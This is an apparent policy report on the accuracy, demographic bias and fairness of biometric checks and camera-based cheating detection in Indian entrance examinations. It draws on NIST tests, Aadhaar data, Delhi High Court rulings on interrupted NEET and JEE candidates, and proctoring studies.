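The rates in these calculations are illustrative. At a false non-match rate of 1%, the gate check would stop 20,000 of 2 million genuine candidates at the first attempt. That averages three or four people at each of NEET's 5,440 centres in India, but one badly placed camera could stop dozens at a single centre.

A second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first, such as an outdated photograph. If failures were independent, only 1% of the 20,000, or 200 people, would fail twice, but shared causes make the number higher. Engineers use the term "false reject rate" for the result of a whole transaction, including retries. An authority should check whether a supplier is quoting this rate or the rate for a single attempt.

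In a one-to-many search, even a tiny error rate has many chances to do harm. Let N be the number of people in the database, here 2 million, and f the false match rate, here one in a million:

- Expected false matches per search = N × f = 2.
- Probability of at least one false match in a search = 1 − (1 − f)^N ≈ 86%.
- Expected false pairs if everyone is compared with everyone = f × N(N − 1)/2 ≈ 2 million.

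The 86% figure depends on the comparisons being independent, meaning that one false match makes another neither more nor less likely. The two expected counts require only that the average rate be correct. Comparisons of real faces are not independent, because siblings look alike and some people resemble many others. False matches would therefore cluster, affecting fewer candidates but giving some of them several false matches each.

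The formulas also fail for some products. NIST explains that some algorithms adjust each score based on the rest of the database, or search an index instead of comparing every entry, and that some of these keep false alarms roughly constant as the database grows. An index can make it harder to delete a person's entry, which an authority should know before promising to remove candidates' faces.

According to the formulas, software that does compare every entry would need a false match rate of about one in two billion to limit false alarms to one search in a thousand. There would still be around 1,000 false pairs among 2 million people, and the stricter threshold would miss more real duplicates.

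Narrowing the search reduces the number of false matches. At a false match rate of one in a million, comparing 10,000 already irregular applications with each other produces about 50 false pairs, while comparing 2 million new candidates with 10 million from earlier years produces about 20 million.

### Ordinary failures and deliberate deception

Most false non-matches probably have ordinary causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives two examples from photography: poor lighting under-exposes dark skin, and a camera not adjusted for a very tall or short person records the face at an angle. Old stored photographs are another cause, particularly for teenagers whose Aadhaar record still has a childhood picture.

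The Indian government told parliament that fingerprint failures often result from old age, manual work or a "biometric lock", a setting that lets people block the use of their own biometrics. Few candidates have worn-down fingerprints, but some will have set the lock and forgotten it.

Sometimes an outage prevents the software from making a comparison. Aadhaar's authentication service was down for 54 hours and 33 minutes between January and September 2023, according to Biometric Update's *UIDAI defends Aadhaar authentication uptime as system passes 100B transactions*. That was less than 1% of the time, but an outage could fall on the one afternoon when NEET takes place. A lost connection is not evidence about the candidate, so the system should record it separately from a mismatch.

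Cheats can also try to fool the camera with a photograph, a screen or a mask. A liveness check tests whether a living person is in front of it. Some systems ask the person to blink or turn their head, while others look for traces of paper or pixels in the image. These checks have their own thresholds and error rates. If the matcher rejects 1% of genuine candidates and the liveness check rejects another 0.5%, about 30,000 of 2 million genuine candidates fail at the first attempt.

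An operator at a staffed gate would notice somebody holding up a photograph, so liveness checks matter more for the photo candidates take at home for the application form. Someone can also submit a recording through software that imitates a webcam. Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) examined the exam programs used in American law schools in *Watching the watchers*. They found that the programs with virtual-camera checks relied on lists of known products, and judged that a student with a computing background could get round them. Neither liveness checks nor virtual-camera checks stop a solver who appears in person, since the solver is alive and present.

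In a morphing attack, the candidate and the solver blend their portraits into one picture and submit it with the application, so the stored template is close to those of both people. The solver's live face may then score above the threshold at the gate, without a forged card or a fault in the matcher. A higher threshold makes this harder, because a blend resembles each person less than their own photograph does, but it also rejects more honest candidates. Taking the application photograph live, as NEET has done since 2026, is a better defence if the software can detect substituted video. Comparing the picture with an older Aadhaar record gives further protection.

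NIST published an evaluation of automated morph detection in 2020. NIST tests morph detection and liveness separately from matching, so a high rank for matching is no evidence that a product can detect morphs or check liveness.

### What the latest tests found

*FRTE 1:1 Verification*, by Neurotechnology, a competitor in the rankings, summarises NIST's most recent published standings for one-to-one matching, which cover one algorithm from each of 451 developers as of 19 October 2026. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give a fixed false match rate and then measures how many genuine pairs it rejects. The last column of the table applies those rates to 2 million candidates.

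| Photographs compared | False match rate | Lowest FNMR | Median FNMR | Genuine candidates rejected out of 2 million (lowest / median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police portraits taken 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% | 3,800 / 12,200 |
| Visa portrait and border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% | 2,800 / 15,600 |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% | 5,600 / 94,000 |
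| Border photograph and unattended kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% | 66,800 / 263,400 |

The best face-matching software is very accurate, but the choice of supplier and the quality of the photographs both make a large difference. The leading algorithm failed about 24 times as often with kiosk pictures as with visa and border pictures, even though the kiosk test allowed more false matches. Many people in the kiosk pictures are looking down, and some faces are partly cut off. Between March 2023 and October 2026, the lowest error rate for visa and border photographs fell only from 0.16% to 0.14%, so an authority that already uses a leading algorithm now has more to gain from better cameras and photographs than from better software.

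The illustrative 1% rate is realistic for good but not leading software. An algorithm from Iris ID wrongly rejected 1.08% of pairs of border photographs showing the same person and ranked 112th of more than 350, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

The police portraits suggest that good software can still match faces as people age, but they show only adults. Matching is harder when a candidate's stored picture was taken at age ten.

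For one-to-many searches, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another supplier, reported first place in most of NIST's face tests, including one with a database of 12 million people. It also reported over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry when searching for border photographs among visa pictures. In 2024, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people who were in the database, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). At the same setting, it returned a false match in one of every thousand searches for people who were not in the database. If that false-match rate held for an examination database, 2 million such searches would wrongly match about 2,000 candidates with somebody else.

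Fingerprint searches can be even more accurate under test conditions. NIST resumed testing them in 2025 after a gap of 13 years. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale* reports that Idemia's software missed 0.03% of people in a set of 1.6 million images of index fingers, with false alarms in at most one search per thousand.

### Differences by sex, age and origin

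An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. In 2019 NIST ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. In one-to-one matching, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as frequent for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no gap between Asian and white faces, which may reflect the photographs used to train them, though NIST did not test that explanation.

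False match rates still differ between demographic groups. NIST's 2025 slides include an algorithm whose threshold was meant to give about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. The actual rate was about one in 24,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, about one in 3,700 for Indian men of the same age, and about one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under. In general, NIST finds more false matches among women, among Asian and African faces, and among the old and the very young, though some algorithms are exceptions.

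These differences have opposite effects in the two kinds of check. At the gate, a high false match rate helps an impostor of the same sex, age and origin as the candidate. In a duplicate search, it throws suspicion on innocent people. NIST (2022) gives a version of the search formula that takes the groups into account:

Expected false matches for a person in group i = the sum, over every group j, of n_j × FMR_ij.

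Here n_j is the number of people from group j in the database, and FMR_ij is the rate at which members of groups i and j falsely match. In NIST's invented example, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Women falsely match each other once in 100,000 comparisons, men falsely match each other once in 10 million, and women and men never falsely match. A search for a woman gives 0.2 expected false matches, 25 times the 0.008 for a man, even though the database holds fewer women.

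Suppliers often calibrate thresholds on their own collections of photographs, which may contain few Indian teenagers. In NIST's example, the actual false-match rate for Indian men was about nine times the intended rate. At that ratio, a threshold sold as giving one false match per million comparisons would give about nine when the software compared a man with a million other men. NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the most false matches. This reduces false matches for that group, but the software will then miss more duplicates in every group.

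False non-matches vary less between groups than false matches do, and depend more on how the photo is taken. Good lighting and an adjustable camera at the gate therefore make the check fairer as well as more accurate.

### Published Aadhaar error rates

UIDAI has not published a false non-match rate for face authentication of examination candidates. The available figures mix fingerprints, eye scans and faces, and come mainly from welfare and banking. Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* reports that 20.3 million of about 312 million monthly biometric authentications, or 6.5%, fail. It contrasts this failure rate with the 98–99% accuracy that UIDAI reported to Parliament for controlled tests of fingerprints and eye scans.

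It is unclear which transactions the 6.5% failure rate covers, because the same article gives a volume of about 96 million biometric authentications a day, or nearly 3 billion a month. The rate counts attempts, and one person may fail several times. It is also not a false non-match rate, since a failure can come from a misplaced finger or, occasionally, an impostor. If 6.5% of 2 million candidates failed at the first attempt, that would be 130,000 people, or about 24 per centre. The true number could well be lower, because candidates are younger than many welfare recipients and their fingers are less worn.

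Older figures for government services were worse. In 2018 UIDAI's chief executive told the Supreme Court that 12% of authentications for these services failed, up from 3.6% in 2013, according to Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent*. Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny* reports that in 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee heard of high failure rates and called for a review of UIDAI. These figures provide little evidence of how well a modern face matcher performs on a teenager, but they do show that rates from controlled tests can be a poor guide to a national system in daily use.

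### The Examplify study of 2022

Burgess and colleagues reverse-engineered Examplify, an examination program then used by 99 of the 180 leading American law schools. It compared the student's face with a stored photograph before the examination and, if the school chose, again at intervals during it. The matcher was face-api.js, a free package with publicly available, pre-trained models.

The researchers ran it on four collections of photographs. In each, they compared a person's earliest picture with up to 50 later ones of the same person, or with pictures of 50 other people. The average false non-match rate was 11.47%, but it ranged from 0.66% on government photographs to 22% on a collection taken in uncontrolled conditions. The trade-off for the low rate on the government photographs was that the software also accepted 21% of the comparisons between different people.

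They broke down the false non-match rate by race for three of the collections:

| Photographs | Black | White | Asian | Indian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH-II, government photographs | 0.57% | 1.1% | 0.0% | – | 0.1% |
| LFWA+, uncontrolled photographs | 23% | 22% | 18% | 21% | – |
| VGGFace2, from image searches | 20% | 13% | 14% | 11% | – |

Black people had the highest rate in two of the collections, clearly so in VGGFace2, and white people had the highest in the third. The photographs affected the rate more than race did, which makes the gaps between groups hard to predict or correct. In separate tests, changes in lighting and strong turns of the head also caused more failures. An honest student may well move their head during a long examination, or start in daylight and finish after dark.

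The 11.47% is now an old figure for one free model. In NIST's 2026 tests, the median developer's algorithm rejects 0.78% of genuine pairs when comparing visa and border photographs, at a false match rate thousands of times lower than any that Burgess and colleagues measured for face-api.js. The tests used different photographs, so the two figures give only a rough measure of progress, but much better software is clearly available. Buyers still cannot tell from a product's name which matcher it uses. An authority can require the supplier to state the algorithm and version in the contract, and to show how that version performed in NIST's tests.

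### From the laboratory to the gate

NIST tests the software on stored photographs, so it does not test the queue, the camera or the connection. It also does not test finished commercial products. After a study of face recognition at airports, NIST (2021) quoted its computer scientist Patrick Grother as saying, "We do not focus on cameras, which are an influential variable". Grother recommended that officials run further tests with their own equipment in their own surroundings.

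Conditions for biometric matching can be worse at an examination gate than at an airport. In June 2026, the NTA's biometric staff had about 41 candidates each to check in the few hours before the gates closed. Operators in a hurry take worse pictures. Sunlight behind the candidate darkens the face, and a thousand candidates arriving together can overload a school's internet connection. Laboratory error rates leave out everyone for whom the device never obtained a usable image or a response from the server.

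A field trial should therefore use the cameras, staff, threshold and software version planned for the real day, and include some centres with poor light and weak connections. Staff should check documents to establish who each person is, and a failed match should have no consequences for the candidate. The trial should record every attempt, with separate counts for unusable images, lost connections, failed liveness checks and mismatches. It should report how many genuine candidates fail at the first attempt, how many still fail after the permitted retries, and how many minutes they lose. Breaking the results down by sex, age, skin tone, device, centre and the age of the stored photograph would show where the problems are.

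Measuring false matches requires a different method, because a trial will include few impostors. The authority can afterwards compare each live picture with the records of other candidates of the same sex and age, which produces millions of comparisons without delaying anybody. It should also ask volunteers, including siblings and people who look alike, to try to pass as each other, and test some morphed photographs. For a duplicate search, NIST advises running large numbers of searches offline before deployment, which would show the authority how many false alarms its own database actually produces.

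The trial has to be large enough to support the claim. If none of 3,000 genuine candidates fails, the authority can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 0.1%. Measuring a rate near 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 candidates. Both figures assume that failures are independent, but a faulty camera affects everyone who passes it. A trial of 10,000 candidates therefore provides much better evidence if it is spread across 100 centres rather than five.

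## When a biometric check fails on examination day

A failed biometric check at the gate is only weak evidence that a candidate is an impostor. Most of those who fail will probably be genuine candidates with an old photograph, a damp finger or a bad connection. Staff cannot investigate each case before the exam starts, so they need a procedure that seats candidates on time and keeps enough evidence to establish their identity afterwards.

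### The NTA's exception rules

On 18 June 2026, three days before the NEET re-examination, the NTA issued an advisory on failed checks. It accepted four grounds for an exception, Free Press Journal (2026) reported:

1. The device or other hardware fails.
2. The biometric data is of poor quality.
3. The centre cannot connect to UIDAI's servers.
4. The candidate is physically unable to give the biometric.

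Candidates in these situations sign an undertaking on a form from the centre superintendent and sit the paper. Staff must finish any outstanding biometric work before or after the examination and may not disturb the candidate during it. Gupta (2026) gives the same account in *NEET UG Re-Exam 2026*. The NTA had set almost identical rules for the cancelled paper of 3 May, according to NDTV's *NEET UG 2026 Exam On May 3* (2026). Free Press Journal reported that in April the NTA had also promised that staff would check identity manually from valid documents.

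None of these reports mentions a limit on the number of attempts. The four grounds also omit two situations that staff are likely to meet. The first is when the scanner takes a clear sample but the software rejects it. A superintendent could stretch "poor quality" to cover this or turn the candidate away. The second is when the candidate's Aadhaar record is locked against biometric use, which is how the NTA explained both of the failed checks that reached the Delhi High Court in 2025.

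### A fuller procedure

An authority could build on the NTA's rules as follows:

1. Staff log the time the candidate arrives, then make at most three attempts on the first device. They read the error code each time and stop at once if another attempt cannot help.
2. They try a second method, such as a face check after a failed fingerprint. If the Aadhaar record is locked or out of reach, they compare the face with the photograph from the application form.
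3. An official who does not work for the biometric contractor compares the candidate with an identity document, the admit card and the application photograph.
4. If the official finds no clear sign of impersonation, the candidate enters provisionally. Staff first take a fresh photograph, fingerprints and a signature, and tell the candidate that nobody will raise the matter again until the paper is over.
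5. Staff repeat the check after the paper, before the candidate leaves. If it fails again, they record the result and the authority compares the stored evidence later.

Impersonators can exploit provisional entry. A candidate who has hired a solver could lock their Aadhaar record in advance, so that the system returns a technical error instead of a mismatch. An authority therefore has good reason to insist on completing the check, which it can do at the end of the exam. If the solver leaves before then, it still has the photograph and fingerprints. Having an official from outside the contractor's team do the manual check also guards against the kind of collusion that police allege in Lakhisarai.

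The undertaking needs careful wording. One that a NEET candidate signed in 2025 included the sentence "I will be fully responsible myself for any discrepancies in biometric". A candidate with only minutes to spare is likely to sign this, even if it means accepting responsibility for a broken scanner. It would be fairer to ask candidates only to confirm who they are and agree to a check afterwards.

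### Refusing the check

The NTA also warned that refusing verification without a valid, documented reason could lead to action under *The Public Examinations (Prevention of Unfair Means) Act, 2024*. The legal basis for this looks weak. Section 3 lists 15 acts "for monetary or wrongful gain", such as leaking a paper or tampering with answer sheets, and refusing a fingerprint scan is not among them. The list is not exhaustive, but the closest item is a deliberate breach of security measures "to facilitate unfair means", which hardly describes a candidate who objects to the scan and offers a passport.

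When the bill was before Parliament, the minister Jitendra Singh told the lower house that it did not cover students or candidates (NDTV, 2024). Bar and Bench (2024) reported that candidates would remain under the examination authorities' own administrative rules. However, the Act as passed has no clause exempting candidates, and its penalties apply to "any person", so the minister's assurance gives them only limited protection.

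The penalty is three to five years in prison and a fine of up to 1 million rupees. An amendment would raise the prison term to five to ten years and the fine to 5 million rupees, according to *The Public Examinations (Prevention of Unfair Means) Amendment Bill, 2026* (Dhariwal, 2026). Careers360 (2026) reported that both houses had passed the amendment by the end of July 2026 and that it was due to go to the president.

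The warning also appears to conflict with the 2022 notification that made Aadhaar authentication voluntary. Staff should record refusals and technical failures separately and give the candidate a copy of the record, because a hurried operator might write "refused" for someone whose fingerprint did not scan.

### Satya Nishth's lost minutes

Satya Nishth sat NEET on 4 May 2025 at a school in Meerut, north-east of Delhi. His fingerprint check failed three times between 1.36 and 1.41 pm. He signed the undertaking quoted above and was in his seat before the exam began at 2 pm. At about 2.36 an official came to his desk and had him write something on a sheet of paper. At 3.05 another official called him outside the room, where the contractor photographed him.

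Nishth sued for compensatory marks in the Delhi High Court (*Satya Nishth versus National Testing Agency*, 2025). Justice Vikas Mahajan watched the camera footage with both sides present and timed the two interruptions at a total of 3 minutes 32 seconds. He called this a significant loss in a test of 180 questions in 180 minutes, and added that Nishth would have needed more time to regain his composure, though nobody could measure how much. The agency had given no reason for repeating the check during the paper when it could have waited until 5 pm, and it did not claim that it later found any discrepancy in his identity.

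The NTA argued that Nishth had stopped filling in answers in the last 8 to 10 minutes, so he had time to spare. The judge replied that a candidate may keep the final minutes for revision, and that the agency could not take away part of his time and justify it by how he used the rest.

For the remedy, the judge turned to a formula that the Supreme Court had accepted in 2018, after login failures and power cuts disrupted a computer-based law entrance test for 4,690 candidates. It credits candidates with the questions they would have answered in the lost time, at their own pace and success rate. In outline:

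Extra marks = (time lost ÷ time per attempted question) × average marks per attempted question.

Nishth attempted 156 questions in the time left to him, or one every 68 seconds. At that pace, he could have attempted about 3.1 more in the time he lost. He averaged 3.4 marks per attempted question, so this adds between 10 and 11 marks and raises his score from 529 to 540. The judge ordered the NTA to insert him between two existing ranks, as a "1000A" between 1000 and 1001, so that nobody else would drop in the ranking.

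A day later, the same judge made the same order in the Delhi High Court's *Nishu Maurya versus Union of India* (2025). Officials at a centre in Ghaziabad had interrupted Maurya five times in the first 22 minutes, for 9 minutes 45 seconds in total. Under the formula, the lost time was worth about 27 marks on top of her 472. She alleged that signal jammers, another security measure, had interfered with the scanner. If so, a rehearsal with the jammers switched on would have exposed the problem. The two sides also disagreed by almost an hour about when she had arrived, and the judge could not settle the question because no camera covered the entry point.

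### The reversal on appeal

The NTA appealed, and on 6 August 2025 two Delhi High Court judges set aside both awards (*National Testing Agency versus Satya Nishth*, 2025). Innovatiview, the company that had run the checks, had reported that UIDAI's server returned error code 330, which means that the holder has locked their biometrics. The judges relied on its reports to attribute the difficulty to the candidates.

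Both candidates denied locking their records, and Maurya's lawyer had pointed out earlier that the NTA produced no confirmation from UIDAI. Innovatiview had an interest in the outcome, though it did attach its logs. In any case, a lock would explain the failed check at the gate but not the interruptions. A locked record fails every time until its owner unlocks it, so the attempts should have stopped after the first error code. The appeal judges said it might have been prudent for officials to wait until 5 pm.

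Their objections to grace marks were stronger. A paper examination has no log of when a candidate answers each question, and they considered estimates of lost time from camera footage too subjective. They also cited NEET 2024, when the NTA used the same formula to compensate 1,563 candidates. After other candidates objected, an expert committee found that the formula had produced skewed results, and the Supreme Court approved a retest instead.

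The judges also considered the effect on other candidates. Nishth's 11 marks would have moved him from rank 24,986 to about 17,595, ahead of some 7,400 people. A special rank would not have helped them, because he would still have chosen a college place before they did. The judges feared that compensating him would "open the floodgates" to claims from candidates with even minor delays.

The point about ranks also supports Nishth's case. If 11 marks are worth 7,400 places, the interruptions may have lowered his rank by about that many, and leaving his score alone does not make the ranking accurate. The concern that too many candidates would bring claims is harder to answer. Even a 1% failure rate would give about 20,000 NEET candidates a possible grievance, and no court could watch the footage for all of them. But an authority that stops interrupting candidates would prevent most of those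 claims.

The appeal judges ordered the NTA to streamline its biometric procedures. They also agreed with Justice Mahajan that the agency should set up a body to examine complaints within a fixed time. Nishth had written to the agency three days after the exam, and it had replied that it had noted his concerns.

### A fresh sitting for a JEE candidate

By January 2026 the NTA had a grievance committee. It heard a complaint from Shlok Bhardwaj, whose daughter had been unable to complete Aadhaar verification before a JEE Main paper. Its three members, one of them a senior adviser to the NTA, met him on 24 January and showed him the footage. His daughter was at her desk by 8.53 am for a 9 am start. An invigilator approached her once, at 10.34, for less than a minute, to record handprints. She had opened 68 questions and attempted 28, which the committee took as a sign of uninterrupted access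 to the test. It dismissed the complaint and found that staff had followed the standard procedure. The NTA's procedure therefore still allowed biometric checks during a paper more than five months after the appeal judges' remarks.

On 27 January, Justice Jasmeet Singh of the Delhi High Court nevertheless allowed her to retake the examination the next day. In *Shlok Bhardwaj versus Union of India* (2026), the judge held that the committee's technical evidence was the wrong way to assess her experience. The judge reasoned that repeated failures had made her afraid of disqualification, and that this fear would impair any reasonable candidate's concentration, speed and accuracy, so her continuing to answer questions did not prove that she was unharmed.

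The NTA's lawyer argued that another attempt would be unfair to other candidates and that she could enter the April session instead. The judge replied that her first attempt had been "no chance in the true sense" and that three months was a long time to wait. The appeal ruling in Nishth's case did not rule out another attempt, because he had sought grace marks after his examination was over, whereas JEE Main still had a sitting left.

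The order was interim, and her new result was subject to further orders. The judge did not decide whether she had blocked her own Aadhaar, and stated that the order was not a precedent. That limit matters because a test based on anxiety, with no minimum loss of time, could apply to almost everyone whose check fails. The court listed the case for 27 February 2026, but no later order appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the second score counted.

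At the committee hearing, Bhardwaj had asked the NTA to do such checks after the paper in future. By April the agency had adopted that rule for NEET, though it is unclear whether his request was the reason. Candidates cannot count on a court to enforce the rule in advance. On 18 June, the day of the NTA's advisory, the Madras High Court dismissed a plea for a standard procedure to guarantee a fair and uninterrupted retest, citing proceedings pending in the Supreme Court (Sajeev, 2026, *Madras High Court Declines Plea Seeking SOP To Ensure Fair Conduct*).

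### Extra time, grace marks or a new sitting

Extra time is the simplest remedy because it gives candidates back the minutes they lost. The invigilator notes when an interruption starts and ends, and the candidate keeps working for that long after the others stop. Centres need authority to grant the time on the spot, since it can't help a candidate who has gone home. They also need to keep records, because candidates in the 2018 law test complained that some people had received more time than they were due.

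Grace marks can be awarded weeks later, but they are an estimate. The formula is also somewhat generous, because candidates tend to answer the questions they know first and would probably have done worse on the ones they did not reach. The case for grace marks is strongest when the loss is large and well documented. In 2018 an invigilator made a room of about 24 NEET candidates start half an hour late and collected their papers at the scheduled time. One of them sued, and the Bombay High Court found that she had received 150 minutes instead of 180 and ordered compensation.

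Of the three, only a new sitting addresses lost composure. It is fairly easy to arrange in JEE Main, which runs over several days. For NEET, the authority would have to write another paper of equal difficulty, which is hard to justify for one person but was feasible for the 1,563 candidates in 2024. Those candidates could decline the retest and keep their original marks, without the compensatory marks.

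Candidates who did badly have a reason to exaggerate an interruption if it could earn them another attempt. An authority can limit this by requiring a short written complaint at the centre, before candidates have seen an answer key, and checking it against the invigilator's notes and the footage.

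## Flagging behaviour on camera: methods and measured accuracy

Behaviour software detects movements that cheats tend to make, such as turning round or reaching towards the next desk. Unlike the software at the gate, which compares a live face with a stored picture of the same person, it has no record of how a particular candidate moves when working honestly. Honest candidates make these movements too, so a system can label every movement correctly and still flag candidates who are not cheating.

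### From video to a flag

Products differ, but most follow roughly the same steps. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating recognition in examination halls based on improved YOLOv8*, describe a system for halls in some detail:

1. The software discards most of the video. It keeps the moments when the picture changes a lot, about 3–5% of frames, and counts everything else as normal behaviour.
2. An object detector finds the candidates and draws a box around each one. Xu and colleagues use a modified YOLOv8, one of a family of fast detectors whose name stands for "You Only Look Once".
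3. Another network estimates each candidate's pose. Programs of this kind typically locate the head, shoulders, elbows and wrists. Some also estimate where a person is looking, as the webcam system in *Real-Time Integrity Monitoring in Online Exams Using Deep Learning* does.
4. The software compares the result with rules or with learned examples. A rule might be that a head may not stay turned by more than 45 degrees for three seconds. A learned classifier, which Xu and colleagues use, has trained on thousands of images that people have labelled "looking around" or "passing a note".
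5. Each behaviour gets a score between 0 and 1. If a score passes the threshold, the software raises a flag.

The first step is simple arithmetic. If F(t) is the list of all pixel values in the frame at time t, the amount of change is:

D(t) = ‖F(t) − F(t − 1)‖

The software measures change as the square root of the summed squared differences. It smooths this figure and keeps a frame if the change passes a threshold and is the largest within about two seconds. Xu and colleagues report that this step retains 89.7% of suspicious behaviours, so it discards about a tenth before the classifier can score them. It is likely to miss someone who reads a hidden note without moving much.

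The last step has the same trade-off as face matching, and the customer often controls it. Proctorio, a webcam program, lets a teacher weight each kind of behaviour and change the weights even after the examination, according to *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* by Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues. The program combines the weighted measures into a suspicion level from 0 to 100 and by default treats 60 or more as high. It also counts "abnormalities", or ways a student differs from the group average, so a student with harmless but unusual habits can collect several.

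### Hall cameras and webcams

Most of the published field evidence concerns webcam proctoring, where the student sits at home, whereas entrance examinations use cameras in halls.

A hall camera high on a wall may cover twenty or more candidates, whose faces are small and who partly hide one another. In Beijing, the gaokao system detects head-turning, bending down for a dropped object and communication between invigilators and students, according to Global Times' *More Chinese cities use AI tech to inspect, monitor test violations* (2024). A webcam films one face at close range but usually nothing below the chest, and the software can also monitor sound, keystrokes and the browser. Many webcam flags, such as those for a flatmate's voice or a dropped internet connection, have no equivalent in a hall.

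Error rates measured with webcams therefore do not apply to exam halls, and neither does most of the evidence about cheating by computer. However, the evidence that harmless movements trigger flags, and that the choice of settings determines who is flagged, probably applies to any system that infers dishonesty from movement.

### How the exam-hall study measured accuracy

Xu and colleagues built a dataset called CAN, for "cheating and normal", with 17,000 labelled images of examination rooms. They used 70% of it to train the software, 20% to adjust it and 10% to test it. Their two main measures are:

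- **Precision** = correct detections of a behaviour ÷ all detections of that behaviour.
- **Recall** = correct detections of a behaviour ÷ all real examples of it.

| Behaviour | Test examples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 342 | 96.7% | 85.0% |
| Looking back | 339 | 87.7% | 90.1% |
| Looking forward | 356 | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| Looking around | 488 | 78.8% | 92.2% |
| Passing a note | 475 | 98.7% | 95.8% |
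| All | 2,000 | 91.6% | 91.7% |

Only 17% of these examples show normal behaviour, so suspicious behaviour is far more common in this test than in a real exam hall. That would be true even if half the examples were normal.

The most useful figure for an exam authority is the 85.0% recall for normal behaviour. The software did not label about 51 of the 342 normal examples as normal. It may have failed to detect some of them, but it probably labelled many as suspicious.

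Precision depends on the share of examples that are suspicious, even when the software stays the same. Suppose it labelled all of that 15% of normal examples as suspicious, and suspicious behaviour made up 1% of examples. Out of 10,000 examples, it would correctly detect about 93 of the 100 suspicious ones and wrongly flag 1,485 of the 9,900 normal ones. About 6% of the examples it flagged would be suspicious.

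A long examination also gives the software many chances to make mistakes. At four frames a second, the rate in the study's frame-selection step, NEET's three and a quarter hours produce 46,800 frames per camera. Keeping 3% of them leaves about 1,400. If the software mislabelled an honest candidate in one in a thousand of these frames, each honest candidate would collect 1.4 false labels on average. Requiring a movement to last or recur before it triggers a flag would remove many of these labels, but the software would then miss a quick glance at a neighbour's paper.

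The test compared the software's label for each image with a person's label. It therefore measured whether a candidate was looking around, not whether they were copying. "Looking around" also had the lowest precision of any category, partly because the software sometimes mistook a natural lift of the head for it.

Several inconsistencies in the paper make its figures less reliable. Its changes to YOLOv8 raise average precision from 90.5% to 91.5% in the text, but from 75.9% to 96.0% in the tables. The abstract describes validation on real surveillance video, but the testing section describes simulated videos. The paper lists the use of unauthorised devices among the behaviours it covers, yet reports no result for it. It also does not state whether images of the same room or candidate appeared in both the training and test sets, which would make the test easier.

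Another study of examination rooms, *Cheating Detection in Examinations Using Improved YOLOv8 with Attention Mechanism*, reports a detection accuracy of 82.71%. The studies used different images, so a buyer cannot conclude that the CAN system is better. A more useful comparison would run both products on complete recordings of ordinary sittings, in rooms their developers have never seen, and count the false flags per thousand honest candidates.

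### California's bar examination

California's bar exam for lawyers provides an unusually full count of flags and their outcomes. According to the State Bar of California, 8,920 people took the first online sitting in October 2020. Flags led to reviews of 3,190 of them (36%), and the State Bar sent 432 notices of possible violations. By 8 January 2021 it had upheld 47 and had six pending, according to the ABA Journal article *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*. Even if it later upheld all six, only 1.7% of the flagged candidates would have had a confirmed violation.

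The digital-rights group EFF goes a little too far in describing the rest as cleared and their flags as false, because the bar needed clear and convincing evidence to uphold a violation and may have dropped some cases against people who did cheat. The violations it did uphold were breaches of the examination rules, but not necessarily attempts to gain marks. The flags were not purely automated either. Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* reports that a human proctor also reviewed each recording for anomalies before the bar saw it.

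Bloomberg Tax's *Third of California Online Bar Exams Cited for Possible Cheating* lists grounds for flags that included food, phones and looking off-screen. The notices used wording such as "No audible sound was detected". EFF reported that many people with Lenovo laptops seemed to have been flagged because the software could not use the built-in microphone. Some candidates were reportedly flagged for phoning technical support.

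Other states used software from the same supplier, ExamSoft, with very different results:

| State | Online candidates | Notices or investigations | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8,920 | 432 | 47 upheld, 6 pending |
| New York | 5,150 | 13 | 9 closed, 4 pending |
| Texas | 1,116 | Fewer than 20 | Not reported |

California sent about 48 notices per thousand candidates, while New York investigated between two and three per thousand. The gap probably reflects different standards applied to similar footage rather than a roughly twentyfold difference in cheating, since ExamSoft let each state define a violation. New York and ExamSoft would not disclose how many candidates the software had initially flagged in New York, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap arose before the state's own review.

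### Skin tone, race and sex

In *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022), Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues examined which students were flagged. They collected the output of Respondus Monitor, a webcam proctoring program, for about 357 students at the University of Louisville, using one examination from each of four large courses in autumn 2020. They then grouped the students by skin tone, judged from a photograph.

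| Skin tone | Students | Average flags | Share of time flagged | Share of time face detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 41 | 6.07 | 7.64% | 78% |
| Medium | 187 | 1.91 | 3.33% | 87% |
| Lighter | 129 | 1.19 | 1.56% | 92% |

The main cause seems to be that the program often failed to find darker faces and treated a missing face as suspicious. It also ranked Black students as more in need of review than white students. Men and women received similar numbers of flags overall, but women with the darkest skin received more than lighter-skinned students of either sex. Only 24 women were in this group, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

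To check whether behaviour could explain the pattern, the researchers watched the 298 recordings still available. They saw signs of possible cheating in 12, none of which showed a Black student. The program had rated eight of the 12 as low priority, so an instructor who reviewed only the medium and high ratings would have missed those eight. Students with darker or medium skin were slightly more often lit from behind or from the side, but the researchers doubted that this explained the gap in flags.

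The study covers one version of one product. Skin tone was also hard to judge. Two researchers using a six-grade scale agreed exactly on only 47% of a sample, so they merged the grades into three.

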